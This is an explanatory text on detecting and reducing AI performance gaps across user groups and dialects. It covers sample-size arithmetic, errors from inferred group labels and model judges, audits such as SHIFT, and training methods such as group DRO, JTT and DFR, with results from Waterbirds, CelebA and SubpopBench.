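To find out whether an update has made a model worse for speakers of a dialect, developers have to test it on that dialect. Such tests are easy for a bird classifier, because Waterbirds meets all the requirements of a standard subgroup test. A chatbot in everyday use meets almost none of them:

| Requirement | Waterbirds | A chatbot in use |
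|---|---|---|
| A fixed task | The same question about every picture | Each group brings its own mix of requests |
| A right answer | A label for every picture | Many acceptable answers, which somebody has to grade |
| A recorded group | The background is on record | Users rarely state their group |
| Enough cases | Researchers can make more pictures | A small group may send few requests of any one kind |

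Developers can guess which group a user belongs to, have a model grade the answers, or have a model write the questions. Each method introduces errors that can hide a performance gap between groups or make one appear where none exists.

### How many cases a comparison takes

Suppose a chatbot answers 90 percent of one group's questions correctly and 85 percent of another's. Testers want an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap, and a risk of only 5 percent of a false alarm if there is no gap. From each group, they need about

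$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

questions, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two accuracies. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 percent. The result is about 680 questions per group. If the second group sends 1 percent of all requests, testers would have to draw about 68,000 random requests to get 680 from that group.

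This calculation assumes equal numbers of requests from both groups, but a random sample that large contains so many from the larger group that testers know that group's accuracy almost exactly. They then need only about 400 requests from the small group, though that still means grading about 40,000 answers in total.

Smaller gaps take many more questions to detect. A difference between 90 and 70 percent takes about 60 questions per group, while a difference between 90 and 88 percent takes about 3,800.

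Watching only the average makes a large fall in a small group much harder to detect. If accuracy drops from 90 to 70 percent in a group that supplies 5 percent of requests, the average drops from 90 to 89 percent. Detecting that drop in the average takes about 14,700 graded requests each from before and after the change. Testing the group directly takes about 60 of its requests from each period, and a random sample of 1,200 requests contains that many on average.

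### Many groups at once

Two genders, five age bands, ten languages and four levels of education make 400 combinations. Testing each attribute separately can miss a gap that affects only one combination, such as Claude's low accuracy for the less educated Iranian user in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment.

Testing 400 combinations with 680 questions each would require 272,000 graded answers. Even if the chatbot performed equally well for every combination, the 400 comparisons would produce about 20 false alarms. Testers can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5 percent false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent or less, but requires about 1,900 questions per combination.

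Testers can get more out of small samples by pooling. They estimate a group's accuracy as a weighted average of its own result, $a_g$, and the average over similar groups, $\bar a$:

$$\hat a_g = w_g\,a_g + (1-w_g)\,\bar a, \qquad w_g = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \bar a(1-\bar a)/n_g}$$

Here, $n_g$ is the number of questions from the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of true accuracy across groups. Suppose similar groups average 85 percent accuracy, $s$ is 5 points, and the chatbot answers 15 of 25 questions from one group correctly. The group's own result of 60 percent gets a weight of about one third, so the pooled estimate is 77 percent.

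The pooled estimate is usually closer to the truth than 60 percent, because small samples often look extreme by chance. But if the chatbot's accuracy for this group is in fact 60 percent, the pooled estimate hides about two thirds of the shortfall. If the group had 400 questions and the same 60 percent result, the estimate would be 63 percent. Pooling reduces false alarms, but it also understates real gaps for small groups that differ from the rest.

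### Guessing who belongs to which group

A company that hasn't asked users about their group can guess it from their first names, as OpenAI did for gender, or from the way they write. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, the chatbot's accuracy is 90 percent for A and 80 percent for B, and the guess is right for 80 percent of each group. Of the people labelled A, 80 percent belong to A and 20 percent to B, so their measured accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88 percent. For the people labelled B, it is 82 percent. The measured gap is therefore 6 points, while the true gap is 10.

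In general,

$$\text{measured gap} = (c_A + c_B - 1) \times \text{true gap}$$

where $c_A$ is the share of people labelled A who really belong to A, and $c_B$ is the same for B.

The effect is much stronger when one group is small. Suppose B makes up 5 percent of users and the guess is still right for 80 percent of each group. Out of 1,000 people, the guess is correct for 40 of the 50 members of B, but it also puts 190 members of A in group B. Only 17 percent of the people labelled B are in B, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 1.6 points.

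Testers who know how often the guess is wrong can correct for this by dividing the measured gap by $c_A + c_B - 1$. The division also magnifies random error, so they need almost three times as many cases in the example with equal groups and nearly 40 times as many in the example with a small group.

The formula also assumes that wrong guesses about group membership are unrelated to the quality of the answers. A program that detects dialects may recognize only the people who use a dialect most heavily. If the chatbot makes most of its errors on those people, the measured gap can be larger than the true one.

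Asking users directly avoids most of these mistakes, but it creates a record of their ethnicity, religion or disability that somebody could leak, sell or obtain through a court. In some countries, such a record could put people in danger. Guessing creates a similar record, with errors. But a company that knows nothing about its users' groups cannot tell whether one group gets worse answers. Users can't tell either, because each sees only their own chats.

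A test for a five-point gap needs several hundred people per group, so a company can pay volunteers who state their group and leave all other accounts unlabelled. The volunteers may differ from other users, and ten questions from one person are less informative than one question from each of ten people. Even so, this approach is probably better for most purposes than labelling every account.

### When a model grades the answers

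A model judge can grade thousands of open-ended answers cheaply, but it may grade some groups' answers more harshly than others'. Write $s_g$ for the average grade that people would give to the answers for group $g$, and $b_g$ for the judge's average deviation from it. The measured gap is then

$$(s_A - s_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

so it equals the true gap only if the judge is equally harsh or lenient for both groups.

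*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, compared the average grades of three model judges with those of three human annotators on a five-point scale. The correlation was 0.80 and 0.77 in the two better-resourced sets of languages and 0.78 in the low-resource set. The paper concludes that the judges were no less reliable for low-resource languages. But the judges graded an average of 0.29 and 0.35 points lower than the annotators in the two better-resourced sets, and the average difference in the low-resource set was zero.

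Suppose people would give an average grade of 4.0 in both the first and the last of these sets. The judges would give 3.71 in the first and 4.00 in the last, which would wrongly suggest that speakers of low-resource languages get better answers. If those speakers got answers that were 0.29 points worse, the judges' grades would show no gap. The correlation doesn't show this problem, because subtracting the same amount from every grade in a language leaves it unchanged. Using several judges didn't solve it either, since these figures are averages over three judges.

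The judge's random errors can also create a gap. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 percent of the time in both English and Swahili, and the judge grades answers correctly 90 percent of the time in English but only 70 percent in Swahili. The judge will mark 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the English answers as right, but only 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 percent of the Swahili ones. The measured gap is 16 points, although the chatbot is equally accurate in both languages.

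Differences of this kind are common among current judges. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of answers to exam questions, in English and 14 other languages, and asked them to pick the correct answer in each pair. The models were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the models did little better than guessing. They were more accurate in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, although more training text is available in those two languages. The differences between languages were smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business.

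This experiment measures knowledge as well as grading ability, because a model that doesn't know the answer to an exam question can't reliably pick the correct one. Judging a letter or a summary requires less outside knowledge, so the differences might be smaller for those tasks.

When one answer was in English and the other wasn't, most of the models preferred the English answer. Preferences varied more when the question was also in the other language, but Aya-Expanse, a multilingual model, still almost always chose the English answer. If used as a judge, it would penalize a chatbot for answering non-English speakers in their own language.

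Testing a judge usually requires human grades, which are hard to get in languages with few annotators. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests judges without human grades. A program damages a good answer by shortening it, shuffling its sentences, changing its numbers, removing names or adding repetitions, and the judge should prefer the original. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chose the original in 81.5 percent of comparisons in English and 66 percent in Swahili. Swapping the order of the two answers left its verdict unchanged for 63 percent of the English pairs and 48 percent of the Swahili pairs.

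KC used only ten original answers per language, so the exact figures are very uncertain. The damage may also differ between languages. The program finds names partly by their capital letters, so it may remove less in Hindi and Arabic, which don't have them.

Judges can also perform differently across dialects. *Rejected Dialects* tested reward models, which similarly score outputs but during training, on matching texts in African American Language and mainstream English. On average, the models predicted human preferences 4 percent less accurately on the African American Language texts, and they often gave those texts lower scores.

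Researchers disagree on whether model judges are too generous or too harsh toward low-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that judges often overestimate performance in these languages, while Zhou and colleagues cite several studies in which judges gave lower scores to texts in them. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction. They have to compare each judge's scores with human scores in every language they care about, and check the average difference as well as the correlation.

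Research that uses model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings is still limited. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* identified only 33 such papers among 650 on model judges in a large archive of language research. It lists only one of the 33 as combining the verdicts of several judges. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it probably missed some papers.

### Questions rewritten for a group

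Generated test questions avoid several of these problems. Testers take existing questions with known answers and have a program or language model rewrite them in a dialect. The task and answer key stay the same, and testers know which group each version represents. Pan and colleagues tested six varieties of English this way: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern. It would be hard to find hundreds of exam questions originally written in each variety.

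Rewriting also reduces the number of questions needed for a comparison, because both groups get the same questions and differences in difficulty cancel out. If the change of dialect turns 6 percent of a model's answers from right to wrong and 1 percent from wrong to right, its accuracy falls by five points. Detecting this drop as reliably as before takes about 210 questions, each asked in both versions, compared with 680 unrelated questions from each group.

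The rewriting must not make a question harder in other ways, for instance by dropping a number. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) therefore checked whether converting questions from standard to African American English had lost information. *Rejected Dialects* used both machine-translated and human-written texts, which helps show whether a result comes from the dialect or the translation.

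Generated prompts can also help with open-ended answers if testers measure something that doesn't need a judge. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* scored models' explanations with a reading-ease formula and found that they were easier to read when the question was in African American English. On these questions, a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safeguards had reading-ease scores 11 percent higher than the ordinary version, so the safeguards don't seem to have caused the difference. Easier text isn't necessarily worse, but the result shows that the model adjusts its answers to the dialect, which testers could miss if they measured only accuracy.

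These tests work best for questions with a right answer, and they have the same limits as other counterfactual prompt tests. They can still reveal a problem in a group for which developers have no other data, and developers can then spend their limited human-testing budget on that group.

### Where performance fell, and why

If testers have graded cases from before and after a change, they can search for the people it harmed most. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called SHIFT. Its inputs are a model, labelled data from the old and new settings, the smallest subgroup size worth finding, and the largest acceptable increase in error, $\tau$.

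Let $Z_0(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ in the old setting, and $Z_1(x)$ its expected loss on the same input in the new one. $E_0$ and $E_1$ are averages over the old and new data. For a subgroup $A$, the average loss changes by

$$\underbrace{E_1[Z_0 \mid A] - E_0[Z_0 \mid A]}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{E_1[Z_1 - Z_0 \mid A]}_{\text{concept shift}}$$

The first stage of SHIFT tests, for each term separately, whether it exceeds $\tau$ in any subgroup above the minimum size. There are far too many possible subgroups to test them all, so Singh and colleagues split the data. They use one part to estimate the losses and pick a promising candidate, such as everyone whose loss seems to have risen by more than $\tau$. They then test that candidate on the other part, so the chance errors that led them to pick it don't bias the test.

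The second stage looks for the variables responsible. It tests a few variables at a time to see whether a change in them alone could explain the increase in every subgroup. SHIFT flags any explanation it can't rule out from the data. With a small dataset it can rule out few, so an expert may still have a long list to check.

In simulations with a shift confined to one subgroup, SHIFT detected a concept shift in 56 percent of datasets and a covariate shift in 94 percent, compared with 26 and 46 percent for the better of two older methods. In another simulation, three older methods also flagged a variable whose small shift had almost no effect on accuracy, while SHIFT correctly did not flag it. Alarms for input drift commonly have this problem.

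Singh and colleagues also tested SHIFT on a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. The model's accuracy was 6.1 percent lower at a hospital for underserved patients than at the academic hospital where it was trained. In one subgroup, with 41.8 percent of the new hospital's patients, accuracy was 15.4 percent lower. The top variable SHIFT flagged was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers then found that these visits were recorded differently in the two hospitals' data. After they corrected this, the test for covariate shift no longer found a significant drop in any subgroup.

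In another case, a model trained to predict who has public health insurance in Nebraska was less accurate in Louisiana. The researchers retrained it either for everyone or only for the affected subgroup, using the demographic variables that SHIFT had flagged. They measured how well each model ranked people using AUC, where 50 is random and 100 is perfect. The original model scored 69.2, compared with 73.0 after retraining for everyone and 74.8 after targeted retraining. Retraining for everyone harmed one subgroup, where the model scored 41.8, compared with 66.4 after targeted retraining, but both subgroup scores could easily be off by 17 points.

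SHIFT needs correct outcomes from the new setting, which for a chatbot means graded answers. With a minimum group size of 5 percent, as in the simulations, it can't find a problem in a group that makes up 1 percent of users. It works best on tables with named variables. Singh and colleagues also used it to detect drops in accuracy on online comments, after converting each comment into a list of 768 numbers. But to explain such a drop in words, testers would have to choose concepts to look for beforehand.

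An explanation of a shift may fit some groups less well than others. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (Stein, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined a method that explains the difference between two populations by describing how to turn one into the other. When the method was applied to people with low and high incomes, its explanation removed 87 percent of the distance between them overall, but only 73.6 percent among women. For a largely male cluster, part of the explanation was to change everyone's sex. Optimizing the fit for the worst-off group raised the figure for women to 81.8 percent and lowered the overall figure only slightly, to 86.6 percent.

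### Failing groups that nobody has named

Slice discovery searches a single dataset for subsets, called slices, on which a model often fails. It doesn't need a list of groups to check. Domino, a slice discovery method that Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, is one of the methods that Singh and colleagues compare with SHIFT.

A typical method starts with inputs, answers and a grade for each answer. It converts each input into a list of numbers, so that similar inputs have similar lists, and then groups similar inputs with similar error rates. A person or a language model reads examples from the groups with the highest error rates and describes what they have in common. For a chatbot, the description might be "questions in Spanish about provisional ballots", which testers might not have thought to check.

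Searching through many slices also turns up some that look bad only by chance. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 percent of every kind of request correctly, and testers divide 10,000 requests into 200 slices of 50. The worst slice will typically contain 11 or 12 errors, for a measured accuracy of 78 or 76 percent. On new requests of the same kind, the chatbot's accuracy would be about 90 percent. Testers therefore have to confirm a slice on fresh data, as SHIFT does, but Singh and colleagues note that most slice discovery methods provide no statistical test.

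A slice may also have no clear meaning, or it may represent a topic that is equally hard for everyone. If people from two groups send identical prompts, as with the question about Mother's Day, no method that uses only prompts can tell the groups apart. If the judge grades a dialect too harshly, slice discovery may find the judge's errors instead of the chatbot's.

### Checking a model from the outside

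Journalists and researchers often want to know whether a company trained its model on too few examples from some group, but can't see the training data. Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022), in *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, propose a test that only requires sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs. The auditor chooses a reference population, such as one with equal numbers of men and women, and then proceeds as follows:

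1. Train a "shadow" model on the reference population, using the same learning algorithm as the company.
2. Send test cases from both groups to both models, and record each model's accuracy on batches of cases.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell from the accuracy on a batch which of the two models produced it.
4. Measure how much better this classifier works on one group than on the other.
5. Repeat the procedure many times with another model trained on the reference population in place of the company's, to see how large this difference gets by chance.

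If the difference for the company's model is larger than 90 percent of the chance results, the auditor concludes that the company's training data underrepresented a group.

The test relies on overfitting, the tendency of models to be more accurate on inputs close to their training examples. If a company trained its model only on men, the model will be more accurate than the shadow model on men and less accurate on women. The classifier in step 3 learns to attribute high accuracy to the company's model, and that rule works for men but fails for women. Comparing the model's accuracy on men and women directly could mislead the auditor, because one group may be harder to predict for other reasons. The same difficulty affects the shadow model, so comparing the two models cancels much of this effect.

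The table shows results for a model that predicts income from census data, with a balanced reference population. The AUC is the chance that a method scores a model trained on unbalanced data higher than one trained on balanced data, so random guessing would give 50. The last column shows how many unbalanced models the audit caught at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent.

| Women in training data | AUC of the audit | AUC of the accuracy gap alone | Caught by the audit |
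|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.2 | 61.0 | 98% |
| 10% | 90.4 | 10.6 | 80% |
| 20% | 70.8 | 0.2 | 41% |
| 30% | 59.0 | 0.1 | 24% |
| 40% | 50.5 | 0.0 | 15% |

The accuracy gap alone was worse than guessing because the model was often more accurate on the group with fewer examples. When women made up 10 percent of the training data, the model was right for 79.8 percent of women and 78.5 percent of men. But the accuracy gap did better than the audit on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, when the training data included only white people. Its AUC was 99.6, compared with 79.7 for the audit.

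The audit is good at detecting that a group is missing or very rare, but at a 60/40 mix it did no better than chance. False alarms can also outnumber correct detections. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies trained models on data with only 10 percent women, and the other 900 used balanced data. At the rates in the table, the audit would correctly flag 80 of the 100 and wrongly flag 90 of the 900. Juarez and colleagues did not estimate how common such imbalanced training data are.

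The audit is impractical for today's large chatbots, because the auditor would have to train a comparable model with the same methods, which companies rarely publish in full. It suits small classifiers better, but even there it detects only one possible cause of a gap.

### What developers publish

Outsiders would need such methods less if developers published their results by group. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with new models. In 121 of them (65 percent), they found no evaluation of performance differences between groups.

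Each report received a score from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (a detailed account of methods and results), with 1 for a vague mention. Companies averaged 0.70 on performance differences, and academic developers averaged 1.62. Cohere averaged 2.0, Google 1.33, OpenAI 1.18, Meta 0.75, Anthropic 0.67 and xAI 0. The scores varied too much from quarter to quarter to show a clear trend.

The scores measure how much developers disclosed, not the size of the gaps or the quality of the tests. Languages count as groups, so a developer could earn points by publishing test results for several languages without testing any dialects, age groups or levels of education. The data end in the third quarter of 2025, so they don't include the reports that developers released with their 2026 models.

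Independent evaluations were much more detailed than developers' own reports, with average scores of 2.64 and 0.77 across all the social impacts that Reuel and colleagues studied. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers found many of the independent papers by searching for these topics, and a paper about gaps between groups will naturally describe how it measured them.

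Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for model developers. One said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell a product, affect business results or are required by regulators. Another said that companies concentrate on toxic content because it threatens their reputation more than performance differences do.

Even a short table in each report would help if it listed the accuracy for each group, the number of test cases and how the developer identified the group's members. A school or hospital could then weight these accuracies by its own group proportions to estimate how well the model would work for the people it serves.

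## Training methods that protect the worst-served group

Developers who have found a performance gap can try to narrow it by changing what training minimizes. Prompt rewriting and majority voting leave the model as it is, while the methods in this section change the model itself. Instead of the average loss, group DRO minimizes the highest group risk:

$$\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

Here, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Lowering the highest group risk also lowers the upper limit on the average risk for any mix of the known groups.

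### How group DRO works

Other researchers had already proposed this objective, but Sagawa and colleagues introduced an algorithm for it that works with large neural networks. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights always add up to 1. Each training step has four parts:

1. Measure the model's current loss $L_g$ on some examples from each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
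3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and the step size is 1. The second part gives 0.5 × 1.22 = 0.61 and 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of about 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses stayed the same, the next step would give 0.17 and 0.83. But the model is now learning mostly from the second group, so that group's loss should fall. Once it is lower than the first group's, the weights start to shift back toward the first group.

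An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues picked the group with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, and they attribute their own algorithm's greater stability to changing the group weights gradually. They also prove that if the loss is convex (shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys), the gap between their algorithm's worst-group loss and the best possible one shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the evidence that the algorithm works on neural networks has to come from experiments.

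### Why the method needs strong regularization

The CelebA network that failed on blond men was one of three that Sagawa and colleagues trained by ERM. The other two also failed on their worst-served groups, with average accuracy of 97.3 percent on Waterbirds and 82.5 percent on MultiNLI but worst-group accuracy of only 60.0 and 65.7 percent. Group DRO with the same settings raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9 percent on Waterbirds and 66.4 percent on MultiNLI, but left it at 41.1 percent on CelebA. They describe the two methods as performing similarly, although the gain on Waterbirds was 16.9 percentage points.

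Group DRO had little effect because the networks fit almost every training example, so no group had a high training loss for the algorithm to reduce. Reweighting the bird photographs makes little difference for the same reason.

Regularization means restricting how closely a model can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. The first adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which discourages large parameters. They made $\lambda$ 1,000 times as large as usual for CelebA and 10,000 times as large for Waterbirds. The second is early stopping: they trained the image networks on each photograph once instead of 50 or 300 times. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new examples, in percent:

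| Dataset | Regularization | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Usual | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Usual | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Usual | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Regularization alone lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on the image datasets. A regularized network can't memorize every exception, so it gets some training examples wrong. ERM leaves those errors on the rare examples, while group DRO shifts them to the common ones. Regularization also keeps accuracy on new examples closer to training accuracy, so most of the worst group's training gains carry over.

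Small groups still lose more accuracy than large ones between training and new examples. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on new examples than in training for the smallest group and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the number of its training examples and $C$ is a constant they tuned. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the small group gets more emphasis in training than its measured loss alone would give it. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 percent. With $C = 4$, the correction was too large and the larger groups did worse.

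### Why fixed weights are not enough

A simpler remedy is to give every group the same total weight from the start. Sagawa and colleagues compared this "upweighting" with ERM and group DRO after a wider search for good settings, which is why the ERM results differ a little from those above:

| Dataset | Average: ERM | Average: upweighting | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: upweighting | Worst group: group DRO |
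|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Upweighting achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI. The smallest of the six MultiNLI groups contains only 0.7 percent of the pairs, so giving the groups equal weight multiplies its influence by more than 20. Sagawa and colleagues think this overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. Some groups are easier to fit than others, and group DRO would lower a group's weight once its loss is low, while upweighting keeps the weight fixed.

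For some problems, no fixed group weights produce the model with the lowest worst-group loss. Suppose that training can produce only three models. The first has a loss of 0 on group A and 1 on group B, the second has the reverse, and the third has 0.6 on both, which is the lowest worst-group loss. If group A gets a weight of $w$ and group B gets $1-w$, the first model's weighted loss is $1-w$ and the second's is $w$. One of these is always 0.5 or less, while the third model's is always 0.6, so minimizing the weighted loss never produces the third model. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar example with a continuous range of models. They also prove that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex, but developers would have to solve the group DRO problem to find them.

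Group DRO lowers average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. Whether the protection is worth that loss depends partly on the future mix of groups. On CelebA, group DRO has the higher average accuracy once blond men make up more than about 5 percent of the photographs, assuming that they are also the worst group under group DRO and that the other groups keep their relative sizes.

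### Noisy groups and badly chosen groups

Group DRO assumes that a high loss can be lowered. Suppose annotators mislabelled so many examples in group B that no model can get its loss below 0.5, while group A's loss could be as low as 0.1. With a step size of 0.01, a thousand steps at these losses would multiply the ratio of B's weight to A's by about 55. The model would then learn almost entirely from examples it can't improve on, and group A's loss could rise to 0.5 without making the objective worse.

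Developers also have to name the groups before training starts. Sagawa and colleagues tested a partly wrong choice of groups on CelebA by replacing gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and a double chin. Together with hair color, this gave 64 groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracy across the original four was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent when training used the correct groups and 37.8 percent for ERM. This result is encouraging, but lipstick is closely related to gender. A list with nothing related to gender might not have helped blond men at all. It could even have harmed them, as Gourabathina and colleagues found can happen to omitted groups.

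### Finding the exceptions without group labels

Labelling every training example by group is expensive, and *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often can't anticipate which attribute will mislead a model. Many methods therefore look for signs of a shortcut in the model's behavior.

In Just Train Twice (JTT), which Evan Liu and colleagues published in 2021, developers first train a weak model and list the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model from scratch, giving the listed examples more weight. If the weak model relied on backgrounds, its errors should include many of the waterbirds on land.

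Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopped ERM network shows how well JTT's list of misclassified training pictures could capture the rare group in Waterbirds. The network classified only 7.1 percent of the training pictures in its worst group correctly. If that group was the waterbirds on land, 52 of its 56 pictures would be on the list. But the network's average training accuracy was 86.2 percent, so the list would have about 660 pictures. The rare group would make up only about 8 percent of them, though that is far more than its share of the full dataset. Mislabelled pictures would also be on the list, and JTT would give them extra weight too.

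Li and colleagues identify exceptions from the model's representations instead of its errors. In their example, most circles are red and most stars are purple. If color dominates the representations, a purple circle lies closer to the average star than to the average circle, which marks it as an exception. For each class, their method takes the midpoint between the average exception and the average of the rest. It then adjusts the representations toward this midpoint, which should remove most of the influence of color, and retrains the classifier. They report that worst-group accuracy rose by 20 percent on average compared with ERM, across four image and text tasks and one medical dataset.

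The approach works only if the misleading feature is strong enough. In their theoretical model, the label and the misleading feature each take the value 1 or −1. They agree with probability $\rho$, and the misleading feature is $B$ times as strong as the real one. The exceptions end up on the wrong side only if

$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1$$

For this method to find it, a shortcut that agrees with the label 95 percent of the time has to be only slightly stronger than the real feature ($B > 1.05$), while one that agrees 60 percent of the time has to be more than 2.2 times as strong. The method would miss weaker shortcuts, which can still cause errors.

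*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that measures how much closer each training example is to the average of its own class than to that of another class, and splits the data at the median. The method then trains the model so that the same classifier works well on both halves. These steps need no group labels, but developers then refit the last layer on validation data with group labels and keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0 percent, compared with 83.9 percent for the best competing method with the same access to labels. The competitors' results came from their original papers, so differences in setup could explain part of the gain.

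### Retraining only the last layer

The refitting step in *ProME* comes from deep feature reweighting (DFR). Developers train a network by ERM, freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. The idea is that the frozen layers have learned to recognize both birds and backgrounds, and only the last layer relies too much on backgrounds. In the balanced data, the background no longer predicts the type of bird, so the last layer learns to give it less weight.

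DFR is fast because it trains only one layer, and it can correct an existing model. But the smallest group limits the size of the balanced dataset. With four groups and only eight examples of the rarest, the balanced set has 32 examples. DFR also can't help if the frozen layers never learned the features needed to predict well for a group.

### Comparing 20 methods

New methods usually look good in the papers that introduce them. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models for SubpopBench, an independent comparison. They tried 16 combinations of settings for each method and repeated the best combination three times.

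In the hardest and most realistic part of the test, attributes were unknown in both the training and validation data, so methods that need groups, including group DRO, had to treat each class label as a group. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays, and ImageNetBG tests whether a model recognizes objects on unfamiliar backgrounds.

| Method | CelebA | CheXpert | MultiNLI | ImageNetBG | Average over 12 datasets |
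|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6 | 41.7 | 66.4 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 48.3 | 60.4 | 65.1 | 77.0 | 60.1 |
| Group DRO over labels | 68.3 | 74.7 | 64.1 | 76.4 | 64.5 |
| DFR | 73.7 | 75.8 | 63.8 | 74.4 | 66.2 |

Performance improved consistently on only two of the four types of shift that Yang and colleagues distinguish, spurious correlations and class imbalance. It improved little on attribute imbalance, as in MultiNLI. On attributes missing from training, as in ImageNetBG, the methods tended to do slightly worse than ERM. JTT was barely better than ERM on average and much worse on CelebA. It might have done better if its settings had been chosen using group labels, as is normal for such methods.

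Yang and colleagues then rebalanced the data separately for the last layer and for the layers before it. Rebalancing for the last layer helped a lot with spurious correlations and class imbalance but not with attribute imbalance. Rebalancing for the earlier layers brought a small gain on attribute imbalance, which suggests that ERM hadn't learned good enough features for the rare attributes. Neither kind of rebalancing helped with attributes missing from training. Pretraining on larger and more varied collections of images did help, consistently raising worst-group accuracy.

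The benchmark's most practical finding is that accuracy on the worst *label* can guide when to stop training, without any group labels. On six datasets, stopping when this accuracy was highest gave a worst-group accuracy only 1.8 points below the best that the same training run reached at any time. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left a gap of 15.0 points. The worst-label method worked less well on CelebA, where the gap was 5.0 points. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so accuracy on the label "blond" is a poor measure of accuracy on blond men.

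Raising worst-group accuracy can also make other measures worse. Yang and colleagues found that it often came with lower worst-case precision. A label's precision is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. One model detects 40 of them and raises 10 false alarms, so it is right for 80 percent of the sick and 99 percent of the healthy. Another detects 48 and raises 112 false alarms, so it is right for 96 percent of the sick and 88 percent of the healthy. The second model has better worst-group accuracy, 88 percent instead of 80, but only 30 percent of its positive results are correct, compared with 80 percent for the first. A hospital that has to follow up every positive result with a biopsy might well prefer the first model.

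### When a group has only eight examples

Sagawa and colleagues had more than a thousand training photographs of blond men. For Waterbirds, they split the backgrounds evenly in the validation set, which gave them more waterbirds on land for tuning. Many developers have neither advantage, so *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested correction methods with much less data. Eight of its nine settings used 800 training images and 200 validation images, including eight training images and two validation images from each minority group.

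The networks began with an average worst-group accuracy of 22 percent across the nine settings. DFR raised this to only 36 percent and group DRO to only 48 percent, even though both received the correct group labels. Results varied widely across settings. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2 to 53.9 percent on tissue images from two hospitals, where cancer was much more common in one hospital's images, but lowered it from 7.3 to 4.8 percent on images of faces where a watermark tended to appear with smiling.

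If a group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Suppose one version of a model is right for 70 percent of the group and another for 50 percent. The better version scores higher only 47 percent of the time, ties 36 percent of the time, and scores lower 17 percent of the time. Developers who tune a method on such data are mostly choosing at random.

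The study also clustered images by which parts influenced the network's decision, to find the groups automatically. This produced no usable group labels in four of the nine settings.

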